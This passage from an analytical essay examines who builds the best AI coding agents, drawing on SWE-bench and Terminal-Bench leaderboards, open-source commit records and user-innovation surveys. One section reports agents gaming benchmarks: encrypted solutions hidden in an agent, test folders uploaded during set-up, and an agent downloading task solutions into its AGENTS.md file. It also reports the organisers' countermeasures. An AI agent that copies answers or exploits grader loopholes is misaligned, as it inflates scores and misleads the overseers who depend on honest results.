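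The corrections would probably mostly favour hobbyists. A sample of papers contains only techniques that someone chose to write up, and hobbyists gain little from writing papers. Reynolds and McDonell found in early 2021 that successful prompting techniques had spread mainly through blogs and social media, and they gave up on compiling all the contributions because they were too scattered. Blog and social media posts also disappear. According to Lara Translate, even Robertson's post had gone missing, and Robertson seemed to remember little about it.

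Von Hippel noticed a similar bias in who gets credit for inventing equipment. Manufacturers advertise the devices they sell, while the users who invented them usually have no reason to, so the public associates the inventions with the manufacturers. A lab's paper likewise leads people to associate a technique with the lab, whether or not its authors intend it.

The compute-equivalent gain also introduces a bias against techniques that hobbyists invent. To estimate it, someone has to run a technique on a small model and compare the result with larger models from the same family. Labs have such families and can afford the tests, while a hobbyist with a subscription has one model and a handful of transcripts. The hobbyist's technique therefore gets a weight only after a lab or a well-funded university has tested it, and the paper reporting the result lists someone else as first author.

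## What public leaderboards show about who builds the best agents

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by how many of a fixed set of tasks they complete, and each entry usually names its submitter. Because every entrant takes the same test, a hobbyist can get a measured result without writing a paper. Two leaderboards for coding agents, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, have enough entries for a count of who enters and who wins.

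### Who enters SWE-bench

SWE-bench contains 2,294 real problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the report and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes tests it hasn't seen. Most entrants use one of two smaller versions, Lite, which has 300 of the tasks, or Verified, which has 500. OpenAI selected the Verified tasks by having people filter out those that looked too hard or impossible.

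Entrants submit their results but don't have to explain how they got them, so Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, had to work out who the entrants were. For each entry, they followed the links, searched the web for the agent's name, read the files submitted with the results and looked up the submitters on LinkedIn. They counted an entry as academic if it came with a research article whose authors all worked at academic institutions, and as industrial if its submitters worked for a company. A mixed category covered university spin-offs and articles with both academic and industrial authors. Community projects and individuals acting on their own behalf each had their own category.

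The table gives their results up to 18 September 2025. Scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Submitter | Verified: entries (submitters) | Verified: median / best | Lite: entries (submitters) | Lite: median / best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 74 (34) | 53.7 / 76.8 | 32 (24) | 35.8 / 60.0 |
| Academia | 42 (5) | 36.4 / 67.6 | 25 (7) | 27.3 / 60.3 |
| Mixed | 13 (10) | 46.2 / 64.6 | 12 (10) | 29.8 / 47.0 |
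| Open-source communities | 2 (2) | 67.1 / 70.8 | 6 (2) | 28.7 / 39.0 |
| Single developers | 0 | none | 2 (2) | 29.0 / 30.3 |
| Unknown | 2 (2) | 58.9 / 74.6 | 2 (2) | 42.2 / 42.6 |
| Total | 133 (53) | 46.6 / 76.8 | 79 (47) | 32.0 / 60.3 |

Companies made up about two thirds of the submitters on Verified, and EPAM, a publicly traded software company, held the top score. The largest group was firms with fewer than 50 employees. Seventeen of them submitted 33 entries, and the best of these, from Refact.ai, solved 74.4% of the tasks.

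On Lite, an academic collaboration called ExpeRepair beat Refact.ai by 60.3% to 60.0%, a difference of one task in 300. No medium-sized or large company scored above 49%. But most entrants had moved to Verified by 2025, so the big companies' best agents were probably never submitted to Lite. The Lite results are therefore weak evidence that universities and small firms build better agents.

Independent developers account for only 8 of the 79 entries on Lite and 2 of the 133 on Verified. These counts combine the study's categories for single developers and communities, because it classes Aider, Paul Gauthier's command-line tool, as a community project. Cost may partly explain the low numbers. Nearly all the best agents use models billed per call, and Martinez and Franch warn that this makes experiments unaffordable for people with small budgets, including academics. The few independent projects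 on Verified did well, though, and Moatless, an open-source framework, solved 70.8%, more than any academic entry.

### Counting entries or counting builders

Academia has 32% of the entries on Verified but only 9% of the submitters. One scaffold explains much of the difference. The Princeton group that made SWE-agent submitted its simpler mini-SWE-agent 21 times, each time with a different model. These entries are useful for comparing models, but they represent only one scaffold. If they are counted as one entry, academia's share falls to 22 out of 113, or 19%.

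Counting entries rather than submitters can distort a trend within months. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) found 20 academic entries among the 99 on Verified in mid-July 2025. Two months later, there were 42 among 133. Academia's share of entries had risen from 20% to 32%, although the number of academic submitters was five on both dates.

The median scores have a similar problem. Academia's median on Verified rose from 31.5% to 36.4% over the same two months, presumably because the new academic entries used newer models than the early ones. Academics were the first to enter both boards, when the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks, and those results still count towards their median. Most companies entered from May 2024 onwards, when better models were available.

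Martinez and Franch used a rank-based test to check whether scores differ by type of submitter. On Verified, small, medium and large companies all scored significantly higher than academia. But the test treats each entry as a separate observation, and half of academia's 42 entries share one scaffold. It also doesn't adjust for the date or the model, so the result can't show that companies write better scaffolds. A fairer comparison would match entries that used the same model in the same month, but there may be too few of those.

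The top score, which gets most of the attention, favours whichever group enters most often. Suppose the type of submitter had no effect on performance, so that every ordering of the entries was equally likely. The chance that a given class held first place would then simply be its share of the entries:

$$P(\text{class } c \text{ is first}) = \frac{n_c}{N}$$

Here *n_c* is the number of entries from the class and *N* is the total. For industry on Verified this is 74/133, or 56%, so a company would be at the top about half the time by chance. A run of different companies at the top is better evidence, and Verified has had one. Refact.ai took the lead in June 2025 with 74.4%, ByteDance passed it with 75.2%, and EPAM passed ByteDance in August.

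Teams can also try several models and submit only the best result, as Martinez and Franch point out. Princeton deserves some credit for publishing all 21 of its runs, even though this makes academia's median look worse than that of a group that publishes only its best results.

### Labs and agent companies inside "industry"

The category "industry" is too broad to show where improvements come from, since it groups Anthropic, which trains models, with ten-person startups that pay to use them. Sorting companies by size doesn't separate the two groups either, because Martinez and Franch class Anthropic as medium-sized (fewer than 500 employees).

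Their list of products helps a little, because it has a row for entries whose product is a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as Claude). The row contains seven Verified entries, with a median of 63.2%. In July, when it had only six, they came from Amazon's Nova Premier and Anthropic's "Tools + Claude". Anthropic's best result was 73.2%, behind Refact.ai, ByteDance and EPAM.

The labs account for at least seven of the 133 entries, or about 5%. Their share may be higher because the row leaves out Google's Jules and Amazon's Q Developer, which are coding products from companies that also train models. ByteDance is harder to classify because it trains its own models, but its 75.2% score came from a scaffold that combined models from Anthropic and Google. If we classify the improvement rather than the firm, as von Hippel did, ByteDance was acting as an agent company.

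The 17 small companies are the closest the data comes to a count of agent companies, although some of them may also have trained models. Firms building around other people's models seem to have supplied more of the top results on Verified than the labs did, but they still depended on the labs. The four highest-scoring combinations of models in the study all included Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, so Anthropic, which came about fourth with its own scaffold, was supplying a model to everyone above it.

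SWE-bench no longer offers much evidence about who builds the best agents. By November 2026, its default view of Verified compared models running in the same mini-SWE-agent environment, which the organisers don't try to tune for higher scores. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it removes the competition between scaffolds.

### The open contest on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench comes from Stanford University and the Laude Institute, with tasks from nearly 100 developers. Version 2.0, launched in November 2025, has 89 tasks in areas such as software engineering, system administration and security. An agent types commands into a terminal inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Tests then check the container's final state, but not how the agent got there.

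The official board lists the agent's maker and the model's maker in separate columns, a distinction that a study of sources needs. Copies of the board don't always preserve it. In Codesota's *Terminal-Bench*, a snapshot from 27 April 2026, the organisation column mostly shows who made the model. The startup agent ForgeCode therefore appears three times in the top six, credited to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A count based on that column would wrongly credit the labs with nearly all the top agents.

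In March, *Benchmarks Don't Matter — Until They Do* (Tushar, 2026), a post on ForgeCode's own blog, reported that the agent had scored 78.4% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and traced the gains to fixes for seven ways in which it had been failing. About two weeks later, the blog reported 81.8% with both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In early April, *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a post on a personal blog, compared the agents that ran on Opus 4.6. Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, had 58.0%, and the post concluded that Anthropic "builds the best model but ships one of the weakest harnesses for it".

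Several other outsiders also did better than Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Capy scored 75.3%, Factory's Droid scored 69.9%, and even Terminus 2, the organisers' scaffold, scored 62.9%. On these numbers, Anthropic's customers could get much more out of its model than Anthropic's product did.

But Claude Code's result is unusual. The next table compares the best outside agent with the lab's own tool for three models. The GPT-5.2 figures and ForgeCode's score come from Codesota, and Claude Code's score comes from the blog post. The GPT-5.5 figures come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a later, archived copy of the leaderboard. Snorkel AI contributed tasks to the benchmark.

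| Model | Best outside agent | Lab's own tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Droid, 64.9% | Codex CLI, 62.9% | 2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ForgeCode, 79.8% | Claude Code, 58.0% | 21.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | NexAU-AHE, 84.7% | Codex CLI, 82.2% | 2.5 points |

Agents don't perform identically each time, so every score comes with a margin of error. If two independent scores have 95% margins of *m₁* and *m₂*, the margin for the difference between them is approximately

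$$m = \sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$$

For GPT-5.5 the margins are 2.1 and 2.2, so *m* is 3.0, which is larger than the difference of 2.5. For GPT-5.2 the difference is also well within the noise. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the labs, because it uses the best of a dozen outside agents, which gives outsiders a dozen chances at a lucky score. So outsiders clearly beat Anthropic's tool, while OpenAI's was about as good as the best outside agent. In late April, OpenAI's agent, Codex, used a newer model and ranked first on the whole board, with 82.0% to ForgeCode's 81.8%.

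Faulty benchmark tasks caused some of Claude Code's deficit. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Some depended on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too little time or memory for a valid solution, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests. In one, the instructions specified a different database query dialect from the one the tests required. When Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 with these tasks repaired, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points, the largest improvement among the agents its organisers compared.

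That would put Claude Code at about 70%. If ForgeCode gained nothing from the repairs, the gap would shrink from about 22 points to about 10, and if ForgeCode gained something too, it would shrink by less. The order of the agents is more trustworthy than the distances between them. Across 19 agents, Buchanan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.958 between the old and repaired versions, where 1 would mean an identical order. (On version 2.1's own board, which the organisers run themselves, the labs' tools lead, but few agent companies appear there.)

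### Answers inside the agents

An agent that copies the answer gets full marks on a test that checks only the final state of a container. Terminal-Bench's organisers described several cases of this, or something close to it, in an undated notice.

The most blatant case involved OB-1, an agent from a company called OpenBlock, whose program file contained encrypted solutions to the tasks. The organisers removed it and OpenBlock apologised publicly. OpenBlock had previously broken the rules by changing the time limits in OB-1's entry to the first version of the benchmark, but said it hadn't known this was forbidden. It reran the agent with the correct limits, and OB-1 returned to first place, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025).

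Another agent, QuantFlow's Pilot, uploaded each task's folder of tests during set-up, so it could see the tests it had to pass. QuantFlow said this happened by accident when it adapted its own testing code for the submission, and the organisers invited the company to resubmit.

The ForgeCode agent starts each task by writing a file called AGENTS.md, where coding agents commonly keep instructions and notes about a project. In multiple instances it downloaded the task's solution from the internet and put it in that file, where the model could read it. The organisers list this under cheating, which they define as a submitter altering the benchmark or giving its agent information about specific tasks. But it looks closer to what they call reward hacking, where the model itself exploits a loophole. Their main example of reward hacking is an agent finding solutions online. They also applied the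 penalty for reward hacking, setting the affected trials to zero and leaving the entry up.

They didn't publish the number of affected trials, but even a few could change the rankings. Each of the 89 tasks is worth 1.12 points, so undeserved credit on nine tasks adds about ten points. On the April board, ten points separated ForgeCode's second place from roughly fourteenth, so copying the answers to a tenth of the tasks could make a fairly good agent look like one of the best.

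ForgeCode's score with Opus 4.6 fell from 81.8% at the beginning of April to 79.8% at the end, a loss of a little under two tasks, which may reflect the rescoring. In Snorkel AI's archived copy, ForgeCode is no longer in the top ten. The tenth score there is 77.3%, so its best entry must have lost at least four tasks' worth of credit or left the leaderboard. Snorkel AI gives no reason.

The general picture holds without ForgeCode. In the archived top ten, Codex CLI, in fourth place, is the only one of the three big labs' own coding tools. The other nine are outside agents, still including Droid. Some of these nine may also have leaks, since the organisers may have caught only the cases that somebody noticed, and the scores can't settle this. The organisers responded by requiring a full log of every successful trial and having an AI agent review all the logs for signs of copying. For version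 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, they also moved the tests to a separate container, and they check new tasks by having an agent try to cheat on them.

Leaks also occur outside startups chasing a ranking. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, examined nine set-ups on another board, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In four, they confirmed that information meant to stay hidden, or the test tasks themselves, had got into the prompts, the scaffold or the scoring code. Three of the four leaks were in the current version. Some of the classification required judgement, and the two people who did it initially agreed on 77% of their decisions. The paper does not conclude that the leaks raised anyone's score. But if a scaffold can contain answers without anyone intending it, high scores from well-meaning academics need checking too.

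The same audit shows how easily an agent with web access could come across solutions to SWE-bench tasks. Yang and colleagues ran 40 searches based on 20 tasks from Verified. Seven led directly to the official fix and another 23 led to part of it. Some problem reports already contain the complete solution. Martinez and Franch cite an earlier analysis that found this in about a third of 251 fixes by SWE-agent. All entrants can benefit from these flaws, so they don't obviously favour one class of builder, but they make it harder to tell whether a high score reflects a well-designed scaffold or luck.

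If ten points of the best scaffold's score come from downloaded answers, this contamination makes the elicitation gap look ten points too wide. An overseer who has no time to read the logs might then spend weeks trying to reproduce an ability that the model doesn't have.

### Whose parts are in the winning agent?

A leaderboard credits the whole score to whoever submits the finished agent, but few entrants build one from scratch. Martinez and Franch noted in their earlier paper that both single developers on Lite built on Moatless. One of those developers described the entry as a side project for learning about agents. OrcaLoca, an entry by academics and Intel, improved the part of an academic scaffold called Agentless that finds where in the code a bug is. On Terminal-Bench, Terminus-KIRA appears from its name to be based on the organisers' Terminus 2, and it scored nearly 12 points more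 with the same model. If so, the developers of both agents should share the credit for its score.

Credit is hard to divide between academics and companies because borrowing by academics is easier to see. On Verified, academics published the code behind nearly all their entries, while companies with fewer than 50 employees did so for 45% of theirs. A startup can use an idea from a university's scaffold in closed code, where outsiders won't see it, but academics who borrow usually have to cite their source. The published record therefore probably makes companies look more original than they are, although it also leaves out whatever they invented and kept secret. For 18 of the 133 entries on Verified, Martinez and Franch couldn't even find out which model the agent used.

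As with LangChain and AutoGPT, the maker's class can change while the code stays the same. AutoCodeRover entered Lite as the work of a university spin-off, which Sonar, an established software company, bought in February 2025.

Leaderboards leave out builders who never submit. Agent companies have an obvious reason to enter, since a high rank gives a new product credibility with customers. Labs have other ways to advertise. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, observes that they love to quote SWE-bench scores in their own announcements, which the official board, then rarely updated, might not show. Firms that build scaffolds only for their own use, like the bank with its secret prompt, have no such reason to enter. So we can't tell from the shortage of users on these boards whether users rarely innovate or rarely bother to compete.

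Von Hippel's account of sticky knowledge, in which producers mostly improve what already exists, gives another reason to expect companies to do well on leaderboards. A leaderboard fixes the task in advance and ranks entries by how well they do it, so it doesn't record who first used a model for something nobody had thought of testing. A GPT-3 leaderboard in July 2020 wouldn't have listed the AI Dungeon players who got the model to do arithmetic one step at a time.

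## What open-source records show about contributors

A leaderboard lists who submitted an agent. If the agent's code is public, its version history also shows everyone who changed it and when. Researchers can use that history to estimate how much of the agent its owner and outsiders each wrote, but the estimate depends heavily on what they count.

### From commits to shares

A commit is a saved change to the code, stored with its author's name and email address. Outsiders usually can't commit directly to a project, so they propose a batch of commits, called a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. Every so often the maintainers package the current code as a numbered release for other people to download.

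Researchers can credit commits and merged pull requests to individuals. Releases show only how often the maintainers publish, and downloads are a rough sign of use. (An automated test system may download the same library hundreds of times a day.)

If person *i* made *cᵢ* commits, the share of source class *k* is

$$s_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in k} c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Setting every *cᵢ* to 1 gives the class's share of contributors instead. The two shares can be very different. For example, a startup might publish a coding agent that 100 people contribute to in a year. Ten are employees, who make 800 commits in 250 pull requests. The other 90 make 200 commits in 150 pull requests, mostly small fixes.

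| What the researcher counts | Startup | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 10% | 90% |
| Merged pull requests | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Commits | 80% | 20% |
| Commits, going only by email address | 50% | 50% |

The last row covers the case where two employees, who made 300 of the commits, use personal email addresses. The startup could truthfully advertise that 90% of its contributors come from the community, even though its own staff made four fifths of the commits.

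*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studied three AI libraries up to September 2022, when a single company ran each of them. The libraries aren't scaffolds, but the study matched contributors to employers unusually carefully.

| Library (owner) | Owner's share of contributors | Of commits | Of lines of code |
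|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch (Meta) | 61% | 84% | 84% |
| TensorFlow (Google) | 48% | 85% | 34% |
| Transformers (Hugging Face) | 32% | 91% | 94% |

The analysis left out people with fewer than five commits, so the first column overstates the owners' share of contributors. Hugging Face had only about 120 employees, so its share of all 1,392 contributors to Transformers was probably below 10%. An owner's share of commits can also differ from its share of lines, as in TensorFlow, where Google made most of the commits but wrote only a third of the lines.

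Other projects have a different balance. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which outsiders made 56.7% of the commits to company-owned projects. In Wireshark, a network-analysis tool that began as a community project, paid company developers were 43% of contributors and made 55% of commits, according to figures in *Do software firms collaborate or compete?* (2018). So no standard ratio converts a group's share of contributors into its share of commits.

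### Matching accounts to employers

Osborne and colleagues first merged accounts that belonged to the same person, which reduced PyTorch's list from 3,434 names to 3,058. They then removed bots, automated accounts that do chores such as updating dependencies. Bots had made 28% of TensorFlow's commits but less than 2% of those in the other two libraries.

Next, the team looked for each contributor's employer. A work email address is the best evidence because it shows where the person worked at the time of the commit, whereas a GitHub profile gives only the current employer, if any. From email addresses, the team could identify the affiliations of 49% of TensorFlow's contributors but only 9% of Transformers' contributors. They filled gaps from profiles and web searches, spending up to ten minutes per person.

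The automatic labels matched the team's manual ones for 92% of TensorFlow's commits but only 39.5% of Transformers'. Hugging Face's staff made 91% of the commits to Transformers, so the automatic method must have mislabelled more than half of their work. If other startups are similar, relying on automatic labels would make many agent companies' projects look independent.

Contributors with no visible employer need their own category. In packages for the statistics language R, *University Rents Enabling Corporate Innovation* (2025) attributes 22% of commits to researchers and 6% to company staff, but it also finds a large group of authors whose affiliation is unknown. It suggests that some of them may be company employees who don't want their employers to know. Counting everyone in this group as independent would overstate the number of independent developers.

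Contributor records can also mislead when a project began as a fork, a copy that its new owner develops separately. A fork normally keeps the original's history, so people who wrote code for Google's Gemini CLI can appear as contributors to Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, which began as a fork of it. Qwen Code has 3,990 recorded commits but only 472 pull requests, while Gemini CLI has roughly equal numbers of each, which suggests that many of Qwen Code's commits came from Gemini CLI.

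### Code that an AI wrote

When a person commits a change that an AI agent wrote, the commit history may look the same as if the person had written it. Some agents mark their commits. Claude Code adds a note by default, and *Agentic Much?* (2026) identified 90,321 commits as its work. *Agent or Human?* (2026), which covers 7.8 million commits, excludes OpenAI's Codex because the study's detection rules can't identify Codex's commits. The study counts a commit as human if it passed a bot filter and showed no recognised sign of AI help, so some "human" commits probably contain AI-written code.

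Counting marked commits therefore gives a minimum for the share written by AI. If a share *m* of all commits is marked, and agents mark a fraction *d* of the commits they write, then the true AI share is *m/d*. For example, if 20% of all commits are marked and agents mark half of theirs, the true share is 40%. But *d* is usually unknown, and it depends on the detection method. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, reached its count of 850,157 commits for the second most active agent only by combining all its detection methods.

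It makes sense for a study of sources to credit the person who committed the change, along with their employer, and to record AI assistance separately, because that person chose to put the change forward even if another person or an AI system wrote it. The drawback is that AI systems then hardly appear as a class of source.

### Who contributes to agent software

Few published figures show who employs contributors to agent software. The most useful are in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a study of 15 agent frameworks up to March 2026. On average, 38.8% of a framework's contributors named a company on their GitHub profile. For LangChain, the project with the most contributors, the figure was 37.7%. These percentages include any employer, so a bank employee who fixes a bug in LangChain counts the same as a LangChain employee.

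The study also checked how many early contributors had ties to the organisation behind each framework. It counted people as early contributors if they first contributed within 180 days of the repository's creation. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, 58% of the 80 early contributors had ties to Microsoft. The average was 15%, and LangChain's share was 1.2% of 569 early contributors.

The figure is a share of people, not commits, so it doesn't establish that outsiders built early LangChain. Seven or eight people can make most of a project's commits, and Zhang and colleagues don't break down commits by employer. LangChain also started as Harrison Chase's side project, so for part of those 180 days no company existed to employ its contributors.

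For other well-known projects, even less seems to be available.

| Project | Contributors on record | Measured shares by employer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 5,362 | 37.7% name some company; 1.2% of early contributors linked to LangChain |
| Gemini CLI | 439 | None found |
| Codex CLI | 358 | None found |
| OpenHands CLI | 24 | None found |
| OpenClaw | None found | None found |
| Model Context Protocol | 17,327 | None found |

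The figures for Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and OpenHands CLI run to February 2026 and come from *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026). OpenHands CLI is only the command-line part of the OpenHands project. The last row comes from the Agentic AI Foundation's *Model Context Protocol* page, which also lists 3,688 contributing organisations. That page dates the protocol's first commit to July 2019, more than five years before Anthropic released it, so its counts may include code from older projects.

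Stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like, can't fill these gaps, because even a genuine star isn't evidence of who wrote the code. AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in one month of 2023 but has only 9 contributors per 1,000 stars, compared with LangChain's 41. Zhang and colleagues flagged 17% of AutoGPT's stars as anomalous, for instance because they arrived in a sudden burst from accounts with empty profiles.

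The number of projects that depend on a framework is more informative than its star count because it indicates how far an improvement can spread. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, collected 1,575 agent projects and identified the ten frameworks that appeared most often in the projects' topic tags. MetaGPT had 59,200 stars but only 119 dependent projects. LangGraph had about a third as many stars but 33,400 dependents, and LangChain had 272,000 dependents. Companies run all five of the frameworks with the most dependents, and four of the five belong to startups. Agent companies therefore control much of the code through which an improvement could reach other people's agents, whoever wrote the improvement.

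The study's best-known finding, that 96% of the most-starred quarter of projects combine two or more frameworks, needs more caution. Wang and colleagues' figure would mean about 380 projects with at least 750 uses of a framework. But the ten frameworks appear only 199 times in the study's count for all 1,575 projects. The 96% may be based on a longer list of frameworks or a different way of detecting them.

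### What 13 coding agents have in common

Source code sometimes shows whether projects borrow from one another, which contributor counts don't. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and lists each agent's origin.

| Listed origin | Agents |
|---|---|
| Companies | OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, OpenHands |
| Universities | SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, Agentless |
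| University and company | AutoCodeRover |
| Independent | Cline, Aider, Moatless Tools, DARS-Agent |
| EuniAI, an organisation of unclear type | Prometheus |

Rombaut chose the agents partly for their variety, so the table isn't a representative sample of who builds scaffolds. It also leaves out Claude Code, whose source code Anthropic hadn't published. A project's origin doesn't always match who maintains it now. Cline, for example, has since become a venture-funded company.

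The agents are most alike in their basic design. Seven of the 13 mainly use ReAct's loop of reasoning and acting. Every agent that lets the model choose its own steps also gives it some way to read, search, edit and run code, whether through one general tool or dozens of specialized ones. The agents differ much more in how they shorten a conversation that has grown too long for the model. Rombaut found seven strategies for this. They also differ in how they store their history and whether they assign different models to different jobs.

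In five agents, the model edits files by quoting the exact text to be replaced and supplying the new text. Rombaut treats this as something the teams discovered independently, because exact matching is more reliable than asking a model for line numbers. Copying seems at least as likely. OpenHands, SWE-agent and Agentless all have a tool called `str_replace_editor`, and Anthropic had documented a tool of that name for its Claude models in October 2024. Agentless uses its version only with Anthropic's models. The name is unusual enough that its reuse suggests the technique came from Anthropic.

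Some projects explicitly borrow code from others. DARS-Agent is a fork of SWE-agent, so this independent project got most of its tools from a university. Prometheus runs on LangGraph, so part of its control loop comes from an agent company.

### Thirty-five releases without a clear improvement

Even perfect attribution of code changes would not show who made the agent better. Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured activity and results. They first compared five open-source coding agents with two established developer tools, Microsoft's code editor VS Code and GitHub's command-line tool.

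| Project | Releases per week | Commits per day | Commits per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 | 34.2 | 13 |
| Codex CLI | 12.4 | 13.0 | 7 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 | 21.0 | 14 |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 | 19.9 | 14 |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 | 2.8 | 13 |
| VS Code | 0.8 | 47.9 | 421 |
| GitHub CLI | 0.6 | 4.8 | 52 |

The agents' developers release far more often than VS Code's, but VS Code's developers make more commits per day than those of any agent. Much of the gap in release frequency comes from how projects package their work. Of Qwen Code's 288 releases, only about 43 seem to have been stable versions, and the rest were nightly builds and other previews. That is roughly 1.5 stable releases a week, about twice VS Code's rate, compared with twelve times when all releases are counted.

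The researchers then tested 35 successive stable releases of Qwen Code. They ran every release with the same model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 hosted on their own server, so that only the scaffold changed. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 runs in total.

On average, the releases solved 30.5% of the tasks, with scores between 23% and 39%. One of the earliest releases had the best score. The rank correlation between release order and score was 0.21, which could easily be chance. But the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) used per task clearly rose, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

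The reported agreement between runs gives a way to estimate the noise. A release's two attempts at a task had different outcomes 12.3% of the time. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, two attempts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single attempt. With 100 attempts per release, the standard error of a score is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.123/2}{100}} \approx 0.025$$

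or 2.5 percentage points. Two releases have to differ by about 7 points before the difference stands out. The full range of 16 points is wider than noise alone would usually produce, so some changes to the scaffold probably did matter. But most steps from one release to the next are too small to judge. A correlation of 0.21 across 35 releases is also compatible with true values from roughly −0.1 to 0.5, so the study can't rule out slow improvement.

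The number of authors per release had almost no correlation with the score (0.06) and a moderate correlation with token use (0.43). The amount of code was also a poor guide to the value of a contribution. The largest change added 14,550 lines, mainly to support a new input and output format. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest that a five-line change to default settings may have contributed to a rise in the score from 27% to 34% in version 0.5.1. The paper elsewhere gives the previous version a score of 32.5%, so the rise may have been much smaller.

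The test may also understate the developers' progress. Some of their work went into features that bug-fixing tasks can't measure, such as translating the interface. They may have tuned later releases for newer models than the one in the experiment. Each task had a ten-minute limit, which could have hurt later releases because they took more turns. The result covers only one scaffold and one model, but it still shows that an active repository doesn't necessarily produce a more capable agent.

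### When a company runs the community

Companies own all five agents in that comparison. The code is public and outsiders contribute to it, but the owner usually decides what to merge, so neither "company product" nor "community effort" fully describes these projects.

Osborne and colleagues report that the owners of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Transformers employed the maintainers and set the rules for contributions. Google and Meta also required contributors to sign a licence agreement. One engineer said that PyTorch's maintainers and selected companies met regularly in private to discuss their plans. These meetings would not appear in the commit history.

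The same interviews show why an employer's name is not enough to determine an innovator's functional role. A chip maker improved PyTorch so that it would run well on the company's chips, which makes the company closer to a supplier than a user in von Hippel's terms. Some companies also paid consultancies to do their development, so a consultant's email address may not identify the client who wanted the change.

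Users contribute in ways that commits don't capture. People opened 9,951 issues (bug reports and requests) for Gemini CLI in its first 224 days. Some must have contained the sticky knowledge that von Hippel describes, such as exactly how the agent fails on an unusual project. If a Google engineer then writes the fix, the commit history shows it as Google's work. Under von Hippel's rule, Google would also get the credit unless the user had already got a solution working. Issues sometimes include such a solution.

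Ownership can take several forms. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) sorts 14 open language-model projects into five organisational types, from projects controlled by one company to grassroots groups sponsored by a company or non-profit. A project can also change type. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, whose leading members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2025). By then the protocol's software kits had more than 97 million downloads a month, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

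Moving to a foundation changes who owns a project, but the same people may keep writing it. Osborne and colleagues cite research on OpenStack, a cloud-computing project under a foundation, in which 10% of the companies made 80% of the commits. IBM dominated projects at the Eclipse Foundation long after setting it up. A dataset on agent software should therefore record both who wrote each change and who had the power to accept it. If an independent developer fixes a bug in Codex CLI, the dataset would list the developer as the author and OpenAI as the party with the power to accept the fix, because OpenAI can review it before it reaches users. If OpenAI rejects the fix, the developer can still publish it in a fork.

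## What surveys and lead-user studies can add

Papers, leaderboards and code repositories miss people who find a better way to use a model but never publish it. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a study of software developers in small Italian firms, found that they got better at prompting through trial and error and by swapping tips with colleagues. One developer who seldom went to the office rarely had such conversations. Nothing the developers learned this way would appear in a commit history, so researchers have to ask them about it.

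### How many users innovate

In a survey of 1,173 British consumers published in 2012, von Hippel, Jeroen de Jong and Stephen Flowers found that 6.1% had created or modified a product for their own use in the previous three years. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points.

Studies of particular products find higher rates. The eight that von Hippel collects in *Democratizing Innovation* range from about 10% of people on the mailing lists of outdoor-equipment catalogues to 36% in firms that install pipe hangers. Surgeons at German university clinics are at 22%, and Australian libraries, which reprogrammed their computerised catalogues, are at 26%. (The book's table lists 37.8% for four extreme sports, but that is the response rate to the questionnaire. The text says that 32% had innovated.)

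Von Hippel warns against applying these rates to all users. People who have invented something are more likely to return a questionnaire about inventing, and most of the studies covered users who care a great deal about the product. The same would be true of AI. Surveys might find that 30% of hobbyists who run models at home had invented a technique, compared with 3% of all chatbot subscribers, and both figures could be right.

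A minority of users does most of the inventing, even among keen users. Urban and von Hippel surveyed people from firms that used circuit-board design software, and sorted them into 38 lead users and 98 others. Of the lead users, 87% had built or modified their own software, compared with 1% of the others. This contrast may be partly circular, because having built one's own system was also the best indicator of being a lead user.

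Few firms reveal their innovations to others. *Free in, free out?* (De Jong and Flowers, 2018) reports a telephone survey of 1,004 British firms with 10 to 250 employees. Only 23 had revealed an innovation of their own without direct payment, mostly to existing contacts and in the hope of some later benefit. Other surveys have found that between 18% and 54% of firms innovate as users. If 18% of the British firms did, about 180 had something to reveal, and roughly one in eight of those revealed it. Code and prompts are easier to share than machinery, so the proportion may be higher in AI, but many firms probably keep their improvements secret, as the bank does with its prompt.

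### Many ideas or valuable ones

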